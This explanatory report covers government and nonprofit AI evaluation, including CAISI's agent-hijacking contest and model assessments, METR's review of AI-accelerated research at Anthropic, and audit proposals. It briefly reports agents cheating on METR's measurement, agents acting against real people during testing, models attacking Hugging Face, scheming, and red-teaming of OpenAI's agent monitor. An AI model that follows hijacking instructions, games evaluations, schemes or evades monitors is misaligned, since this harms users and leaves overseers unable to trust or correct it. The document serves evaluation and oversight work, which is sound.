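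With this many attempts, even a very secure model was likely to fail at least once. If the participants had spread their attempts evenly, each model would have faced about 19,000, and one that failed only once in 10,000 attempts would still have had an 85% chance of failing at least once. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and the more capable models weren't always more secure. A company choosing a model for an agent that reads customers' messages therefore needs to compare security separately from capability.

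After the contest, the researchers tried the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten a resistant model were particularly likely to work on less resistant ones, but not the other way round. Evaluators can therefore use attacks that beat the most resistant models as a demanding test for all the others, whereas a test built from attacks on less resistant models would make a new model look safer than it is. Some families of attack worked across many models and situations, possibly because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions.

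The contest can't show how often attackers hijack agents in ordinary use, because participants were trying to win and could keep varying attacks that had nearly worked. CAISI helped design the analysis and receives the contest data, which it plans to use to improve its own tests.

### DeepSeek, 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, CAISI published an assessment of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The American models' lead was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

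The security results were worse for DeepSeek. Agents running on its most secure model were 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The ratio alone doesn't show how serious this is, since it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models.

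Lutnick said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests support the narrower conclusion that these DeepSeek models were easier to misuse and less capable. Whether a business should use one also depends on where it runs the model, what it lets the model do and what the alternatives cost.

CAISI went on to assess Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI (2026) reports these results, among others:

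| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (285 hard security puzzles) | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | n/a | 63% | 79% |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
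| Overall score | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1,260 |

### How CAISI turns scores into months

The overall score comes from the same kind of statistical model as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and it weights the five fields equally. CAISI scales the result so that 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten:

odds for model A / odds for model B = 10^((score of A − score of B) / 400)

GPT-5.5 scores 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a task are 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time. CAISI expresses the gap in months much as UK AISI does. V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released about eight months earlier.

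CAISI reports an error of 28 points either way for V4 Pro's score. If GPT-5 also scores about 800, the best American models gained roughly 460 points in eight months, or 58 a month. At that rate, 28 points is about half a month of progress.

The choice of benchmarks matters far more. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro is level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. On CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 is 199 points above V4 Pro, seven times the stated error. CAISI's estimate is more credible than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included tests that DeepSeek couldn't have trained on. PortBench is private, and so are the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that CAISI used, although a few outside parties may have seen those puzzles. But keeping PortBench private also means that outsiders can't check it for faults.

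The gap also differs greatly between subjects. V4 Pro is within three points of GPT-5.5 on the school mathematics test and 34 points behind on PortBench. A company that wants an agent to rewrite old software can expect a bigger gap than one that wants help with equations. UK AISI, which used only short cyber tasks, matched V4 Pro with a model five months older, not eight.

CAISI gave all the models the same simple scaffold from Inspect. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. If those differences affect all models equally, they don't change the lag.

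The token budgets are larger than they look. CAISI allowed 1 million "weighted" tokens per task on PortBench and the security puzzles, and half that on SWE-bench Verified:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose an agent writes 300,000 tokens and reads 500,000 distinct tokens, but rereads its history so often that its total input reaches 20 million. Its weighted total is 815,000 tokens, which is under CAISI's cap. Counting every token equally would give more than 20 million, so CAISI's cap can't be compared directly with UK AISI's caps of 2.5 million and 50 million.

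### Which country's models are cheaper?

In 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. In the 2026 assessment, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model left after it excluded those that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro or cost significantly more per token. It compared their costs only on tasks that both models solved. This prevents a model from looking cheaper because it fails quickly, but it leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which customers still have to pay.

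The answer varies because the two companies price different kinds of token differently:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input (text the model has already processed) | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

If both models read 100,000 new tokens and write 50,000, the Chinese model, V4 Pro, costs 35 cents and GPT-5.4 mini costs 30. But if the task takes many steps and each model also rereads 2 million cached tokens, V4 Pro is cheaper, at 38 cents compared with 45. In practice the models also use different numbers of tokens, so you can't tell from the price lists alone which is cheaper for a given task.

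### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished testing it 22 days later. CAISI (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. In cybersecurity, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. UK AISI found the same on its own short cyber tasks, which makes the result more convincing.

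The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), includes these scores:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (exploiting known flaws in a browser's code) | 21% | n/a | 38% | 41% | 57% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39% | 32% | 48% | 71% | 66% |
| PortBench | 42% | 44% | 61% | 78% | 80% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75% | 74% | 87% | 81% | 90% |

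Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's results contradict this, especially those on PortBench, which Z.ai couldn't have trained the model on.

Chinese models may not have narrowed their lag behind American ones between April and June, even though CAISI's estimate fell from eight months to six. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro have almost the same scores on every test they share except the security puzzles, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's result there from only some of the puzzles. CAISI also left abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done badly, out of the GLM-5.2 assessment, which probably made Chinese models look closer to American ones. CAISI would have to compare both models on the same set of tests to tell whether the lag had shrunk.

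Like UK AISI, CAISI tested the American models' capabilities with their developers' filters switched off. For its security and safeguard tests, it used the American models as the public gets them and ran GLM-5.2 without extra filters, as someone would on their own computers.

The hijacking tests applied lessons from January 2025. CAISI took 31 published attacks, used practice scenarios to find the most effective one for each model and situation, and then measured its success on new scenarios. None of the published attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. Next, an automated system kept developing attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models. Testing only the published attacks would have made it look completely secure. The adaptive test covered just one harmful task and one kind of data, so the ranking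 could change in other situations.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved developing working attacks but didn't state a malicious purpose. A test that used only questions would have overestimated its safeguards.

CAISI ran both Chinese models on servers it rented instead of using the developers' services. This let it control exactly which version it tested. It also reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check its setup. The results may not apply to Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services, which could add filters or change the model.

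Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. That is shorter than the roughly three weeks CAISI needed to assess GLM-5.2. A government can test a model before its weights are public, but perhaps less thoroughly. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out within a week of the model's launch and before its weights were due to be released, but the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run.

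### Guidance for other evaluators

The institute also writes guidance so that companies and agencies can run tests themselves. NIST AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, which a program can run and grade without a person reading every answer. Other documents cover statistics (NIST AI 800-3), monitoring after release (NIST AI 800-4) and studies of how much AI helps people (SP 2400-801). All of the guidance is voluntary. Common practices would make results, including CAISI's own SWE-bench scores, easier to compare.

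Tests can show that an agent is easy to hijack, but they don't make it safer. In January 2026, NIST published a request for information in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, asking how organisations secure their agents. The notice mentions several methods already in use, including least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs. The online shop's refund agent, for example, could be allowed to return money only to the card used for the order, so that even a successful hijacking couldn't send money to a stranger. Another method, the instruction hierarchy, trains a model to give its developer's instructions priority over text in a customer's message. This works only if the model can tell the two apart, and hijacking attacks exploit its failure to do so.

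In its reply, Apollo Research warned that agents could pose threats that ordinary software does not, and might lead to a loss of human control. It recommended more research into scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Scheming differs from hijacking because the harmful goal comes from the model instead of an attacker, but limiting the agent's access helps with both.

On 17 February 2026, CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative with other parts of NIST and the National Science Foundation. CAISI's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes plans to help industry develop standards and lead international standards bodies, support open-source protocols that connect agents to other systems, and fund or conduct research into agents' security and identity. NIST asked for comments on identity and authorisation by 2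 April and planned to hold meetings, starting in April, about what keeps particular industries from adopting agents.

A bank that receives a request from an agent needs to know whose agent it is and what that person has allowed it to do. If every bank checks this differently, a developer has to rebuild the agent for each one. A shared standard would save that work and give evaluators something definite to test, such as whether an agent ever exceeds the permission it presents. Industry knows most about what will work, but large developers may prefer standards that fit their existing products. NIST's public consultations give smaller companies and independent researchers a chance to object.

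The institute also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government. NIST says the agreement supports evaluating AI at the point of purchase for USAi, a government AI platform. This could give the institute's tests more influence than voluntary guidance, because a company that wants federal customers has a reason to do well on them. But a buyer needs to know how reliably an agent does office work and whether instructions planted in an email can redirect it, and tests of dangerous capabilities don't measure either.

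Preparing for failures is a newer part of the work. In May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presented NIST's early thinking on how organisations should handle AI failures. The AI Action Plan had called for adding AI to existing incident-response plans to minimise the damage from failures to critical services. The institute later published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. As its title indicates, the guidance covers incidents that occur while developers are still training or testing a system. UK AISI's accident in July, in which agents acted against real people, happened during testing, so a plan that starts only when a product reaches customers would not have covered it.

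### The institute in late 2026

The institute has done all this on a small budget. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Assuming one specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 specialists and nothing else. The American think tank IFP gives a higher operating budget of $15 million, but estimates that the institute would need at least $84 million a year to carry out its duties under the AI Action Plan, close to what the UK spends on its institute.

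Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026, the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then. Other staff have left too.

In August, members of Congress began to ask why the institute had suddenly stopped publishing its reports. Its last assessment before the halt, of Kimi K3, came out in late July. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the institute more money and support. The institute still had a role in the administration's system for testing leading models before release, so the halt in publication doesn't mean that testing stopped.

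On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the institute. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the department.

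On 8 November, the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISSI.

The institute was publishing again by 24 November, when it released its draft guidance on uplift studies. NIST's list of the institute's work also includes an assessment of GLM-5.3 and the incident practices. The list doesn't date these two but places them after the Kimi K3 assessment and before the uplift draft.

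### Does closeness to the White House help or harm?

Critics worry that politics could affect decisions on cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that officials might change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make such policy.

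Others argue that working near the president could bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money. This argument is reasonable because the institute is small and can't require anything of companies. If its staff find that a new model can break into hospital networks, they need to reach someone who can warn the hospitals within days. That may take longer for a director who answers to the Commerce Department, and for much of 2026 the institute had no permanent director.

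The institute can have quick access to the White House without giving up control of its findings. Officials could receive urgent results first, while the institute's scientists decide what the published report says. An informal arrangement makes it hard for outsiders to know who decides what gets published.

Political pressure would also be easier to detect in some of the institute's work than in the rest. Every assessment of a particular model on NIST's list since June 2025 concerns a Chinese one, and a finding that American models are ahead suits the administration. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the public tests, so outsiders would probably discover a badly distorted result. They can't do the same for an unreleased American model with its filters off. If the institute found a serious danger in such a model and published nothing, outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had passed.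 A rule requiring the institute to publish at least a short summary of every assessment by a fixed date, whatever the result, would make such an omission noticeable.

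## How do governments, companies and nonprofits depend on one another?

No organisation has everything it needs to evaluate a leading agent. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's Astra models on the simulated network Zero Energy, OpenAI supplied the models, an American security firm helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

| | What they contribute | What they need from the others |
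|---|---|---|
| Companies | Unreleased models, internal data, most of the testing | Knowledge of real threats, and outsiders the public will believe |
| Government institutes | Classified knowledge, links to security agencies, official standing | Access to models |
| Nonprofits and specialist firms | Methods, specialist skills, some distance from companies and governments | Access to models and free computing |

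Microsoft works with the two institutes on national-security tests because, according to its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, a company can hire former intelligence officers but can't look up what foreign hackers can currently do. The institutes can also call in other agencies. When they tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, experts from the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts and judged how realistic the tasks were.

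METR has carried out trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with UK AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office. METR is limited more by access to information than by money. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of around $71 million, about seven times the US institute's annual funding. But it has no right to see anything a company wants to keep private, and its conclusions can depend on what companies tell it. When cheating spoiled its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI.

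### Joint tests by the two institutes

In April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly, share research and model access, and exchange staff. AISI published two joint pre-release evaluations that year, one of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and one of o1 on 18 December. Anthropic had released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October and OpenAI had released o1 on 5 December, so people could use the models two to four weeks before they could read the results. OpenAI received the institutes' initial findings on o1 before the release.

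The o1 test shows how the cooperation worked. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) each ran their own tests and discussed methods and findings. They tried the tests on a small development set, read the results for faults, adjusted the prompts and environments, and ran the full set. They then fixed some remaining problems and ran everything again. The early version of o1 often made mistakes when calling tools, so they added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. On cybersecurity, the two institutes got different answers:

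| Tasks | o1 | Best other model tested |
|---|---|---|
| US: Cybench, 40 public puzzles | 45% | 35% |
| UK: tasks for a technical non-expert | 79% | 90% |
| UK: tasks for a cybersecurity apprentice | 46% | 46% |

(Each figure is the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts.)

o1 outperformed the other models in the American tests, but was level with them or behind in the British ones. Solutions to the American puzzles were public and might have been in o1's training data, while 32 of the UK's 47 tasks were private. Seeing the solutions in training could have helped o1, though the other models might have memorised them too.

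Chance could also explain the disagreement. A lead of 10 points on 40 puzzles is only four puzzles, and each American score has a standard error of about 8 points. The British results were a good reason to wait before announcing that o1 was the best model so far at hacking, as someone who had seen only the American results might have done.

In 2024, the institutes tested American models with the developers' help. Their purpose had changed by July 2026, when they tested Kimi K3 together. Moonshot, the Chinese company that made the model, was about to release its weights publicly, and both governments wanted to know what the model could do before attackers could download it.

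Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones, UK AISI's weakly defended network, in one of ten attempts, according to the technology news site TechInformed. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. On a separate set of 41 tasks, The Decoder reports, leading American models achieved full exploits on 20 and Kimi K3 on none. These results suggest that Kimi K3 could sometimes chain the weaknesses of a badly protected network but was much worse at turning a software flaw into a complete attack. An organisation worried about this model should therefore start with basic security.

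### What does a second measurement add?

A second team can notice mistakes that the first team has stopped seeing. Averaging the two teams' results can also reduce random error, but only the part they don't share. Suppose two institutes each measure a model's success rate with a standard error of 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average of the two results has a standard error of about 7.1 points (10 / √2).

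Now suppose the developer gave both institutes the same slightly faulty copy of the model, and that this accounts for 6 points of each institute's error. The other 8 points are independent (6² + 8² = 10²), so

error of the average = √(6² + 8² / 2) = 8.2 points

Even a hundred institutes could not reduce the error below 6 points. The o1 test carried this risk because both institutes tested the same early version, which had trouble calling tools.

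A second measurement is therefore most valuable when it uses different tasks, a different scaffold and different graders, so that its errors could differ from those of the first. This is why the two institutes' matching results for GLM-5.2 are convincing.

The drawback of using two very different tests is that when their results disagree, nobody can tell which difference between the tests is responsible. The institutes could therefore run a small set of shared tasks as well as their own. A disagreement on the shared tasks would suggest a problem with the scaffolds or grading, while a disagreement only on the separate tasks would suggest that those tasks measured different skills.

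Some overlap between evaluators' tests is useful. METR and UK AISI have both tried to get past the systems that AI companies use to monitor their internal agents, and one team may find a weakness that the other misses. But several organisations running nearly identical tests before a release can waste developers' and evaluators' time, especially when they repeat a public benchmark in the same scaffold rather than run new private tests.

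### What companies agree to share

The American institute signed its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

The new agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after their public release. Developers may also provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

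Testing after release matters because there is little time to test beforehand. In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI expected users to find ways to get better performance from the model than the institutes had. The institutes had also spent much less on each task than paying a person to do it would cost. A later test can use a better scaffold and a larger budget, but by then people are already using the model.

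A company's work with the institutes can go beyond giving them access to its models, and it can differ considerably between the two. Microsoft and NIST plan to develop shared datasets and procedures for adversarial assessments, in which testers look for misuse and unexpected failures. Microsoft's partnership with UK AISI, announced at the same time, covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations.

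All these agreements are voluntary, and none lets an institute veto a release. The institutes have also been careful not to approve models. They wrote in the o1 report that nobody should take the results as a sign that the system was safe or appropriate to release.

### How results enter a company's decisions

Several developers have published safety frameworks, in which they name dangerous capabilities and say what they will do if a model reaches them. METR lists such policies from eight companies, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. A company might promise stronger protection against theft once a model can do a certain kind of research by itself. The company tests each new model, compares the results with its threshold and decides which safeguards to apply.

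Developers usually describe their tests in a system card, a document they publish with a new model. Outside evaluators may contribute results to it or publish them separately. METR published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The developer still decides what the results mean under its framework, which leaves room for disagreement when a model is close to a threshold.

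METR and Anthropic had such a disagreement in 2026. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that the dangers from its models are acceptably low. One section of its February report covered the risk that AI might take over AI research and speed it up too much. In May, METR (2026) judged that this section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, the wording of its questions and how hard it is for people to answer such questions accurately. METR had seen this last problem in its own trial with programmers.

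Anthropic published another risk report in August, and this time METR could read a private version too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But METR disputed how close Anthropic was to needing a different rating, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

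According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of the report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but few readers would have guessed that it was so close to two.

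METR's review appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models it discussed. That was too late to affect how Anthropic handled those models in July, but the company will have to answer a published objection in its next risk report.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A second METR report, published the same day, is so far the best test of what outsiders can learn inside an AI company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, or roughly half a year of one person's time. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave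 it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the score had grown since October 2025 with how fast it grew between March 2024 and October 2025:

acceleration = recent growth per month / earlier growth per month

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
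| Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 |

A figure of 1.9 means Anthropic's models improved about as much in the past year as they would have in nearly two years at the earlier pace. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

To explain the 1.4, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration since then. Alternatively, other developers may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic has. The first explanation would make the headline figure too high, while the second would be a reason to trust that figure more than the 1.4.

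METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace doubled, AI added 0.8 times the old pace, and without it Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times the old pace. If the pace rose to only 1.4 times the old one, the same share would mean that AI added 0.32. METR called the 80% substantially uncertain, so it is a much weaker estimate than that of the acceleration itself.

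The results mostly concern tasks with clear answers, where progress may be faster than in messier work. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic researchers told METR they saw signs that it might soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

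Anthropic had reasons to care about the answer. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that, during the assessment, chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower progress and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Faster progress might have embarrassed the company after Amodei's call, but it might also have attracted investors.

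### What the public could not see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If it did, METR was entitled to disclose the removal and whether any findings depended heavily on what was missing. The report opens with such a notice. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

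Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. This is plausible, because a competitor would want to know which research methods were working, but the same information would help outsiders judge whether the acceleration was real. METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers had seen the evidence that was redacted and were still uncertain how to interpret it, so readers who can't see it have to place a lot of trust in METR's judgement.

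METR disclosed two other limits. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Disclosing these problems doesn't remove them, but it lets readers take them into account. If METR hadn't mentioned the compute check, nobody outside would have known it was planned.

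Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had set a higher standard in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), an essay that gives her personal views. She argues that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can form their own opinions. She thought METR had come close to this in August, when it investigated how OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. The Anthropic assessment fell well short of her standard.

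One improvement would be to let a second evaluator, such as UK AISI, read the redacted evidence in confidence and publish whether it reached the same conclusion. Readers would still have to trust someone, but they would no longer depend on a single team. Anthropic would have to accept a slightly higher risk of a leak.

### The international network

Governments also depend on one another, because few of them have the resources to develop every kind of test. In November 2024, the US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Like the British and American institutes, the network dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) in December 2025. The new name fits its practical work, which is mainly on methods of measurement.

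NIST announced in February 2026 that the network had published a list of key practices and open questions. Members met in Seoul in July to continue the work. The network's guidance on automated tests includes some of the practices they agree on, such as keeping the tasks used for tuning separate from those used for the final score.

The guidance lets evaluators decide how far to standardise scaffolds, and the 2025 joint exercise showed how hard it is to grade agents consistently across languages.

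A small institute can save a lot of work by using methods that others have already tested. Agreed methods would also help governments compare results without sharing secret tasks. But the network can't give its members access to a company's model. China also isn't a member, although Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models. The United Kingdom has made separate arrangements with some countries, including a May 2026 agreement with Australia on evaluation methods.

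### Can invited evaluators be independent?

An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to soften its criticism. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. So far, its experience with Anthropic is encouraging. METR publicly criticised the February risk report in May, and Anthropic gave METR staff access three months later. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access".

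However, one example can't show that criticism is safe, because the companies that invite critics are probably those with least to fear from them, and nobody hears about investigations that companies never allowed. "Employee-like" access also has limits. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models during the assessment. Governments can interfere with access too. In September, the White House asked American companies to keep new models from UK AISI.

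Money creates a different conflict. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations, so losing Anthropic's free tokens would hurt its research but probably not close it down. A commercial firm that earns large fees from a developer would have more to lose. Job offers, like the one METR disclosed, can also create a conflict that rules on shareholding don't cover, because few people have the skills for this work and the companies they examine are often the ones that want to hire them.

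Developers have good reasons for secrecy. Information about a dangerous capability could help criminals, and every outsider with access is another possible source of leaks. In August, METR described two security incidents from earlier in the year. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the second, attackers probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but a company could reasonably ask how an evaluator would protect an unreleased model.

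Better technology might reduce the need for trust. CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for analysing data without handing it over. Such tools might let a government run secret tasks on a company's secret model without the company seeing the tasks or the government receiving the model. The two sides would still have to agree on what they may publish afterwards.

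### Auditors and compulsory access

On 29 September 2026, President Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with leading AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed it. The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

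In December, the companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
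| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check that the company is keeping its promises |

The order is awkward because the companies can hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards. Those standards are internal, so a company with low standards could pass its audit more easily than one with high standards. The auditors have no deadline. The promises don't cover Microsoft, even though it agreed in May to let both institutes test its models.

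Laws could make some of this compulsory. The European Union's AI Act already allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, request access to them and fine companies that refuse. With such powers, a regulator doesn't need a company's goodwill to get access, but it does need skilled staff to use that access well, and a reluctant company can be slow to explain how its systems work.

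Governments could instead accredit private auditors. A public body could check the auditors' skills, forbid them to own shares in AI companies and assign them to developers, so that no company could choose a lenient one. The companies could pay into a common fund instead of paying their auditors directly. This arrangement would suit governments that can't hire enough specialists, but the accrediting body would need some of the same specialists to judge the auditors.

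Cotra raises a more basic objection. Auditors compare claims with a standard, but she argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to check, and that nobody has settled methods for measuring that risk. She would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish their evidence, which could later support shared standards that governments enforce across the industry. If governments accredited auditors too early, a certificate might give people far more confidence than the science justifies.

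Her objection applies less to plain matters of fact. An auditor can already check whether the released model is the one the company tested, whether its monitoring covers all its internal agents, and whether it has fixed a known fault. A case from 2026 shows why the last check is badly needed. Staff from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the working system, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this. An auditor with a right to return could test the patches by repeating the attacks.
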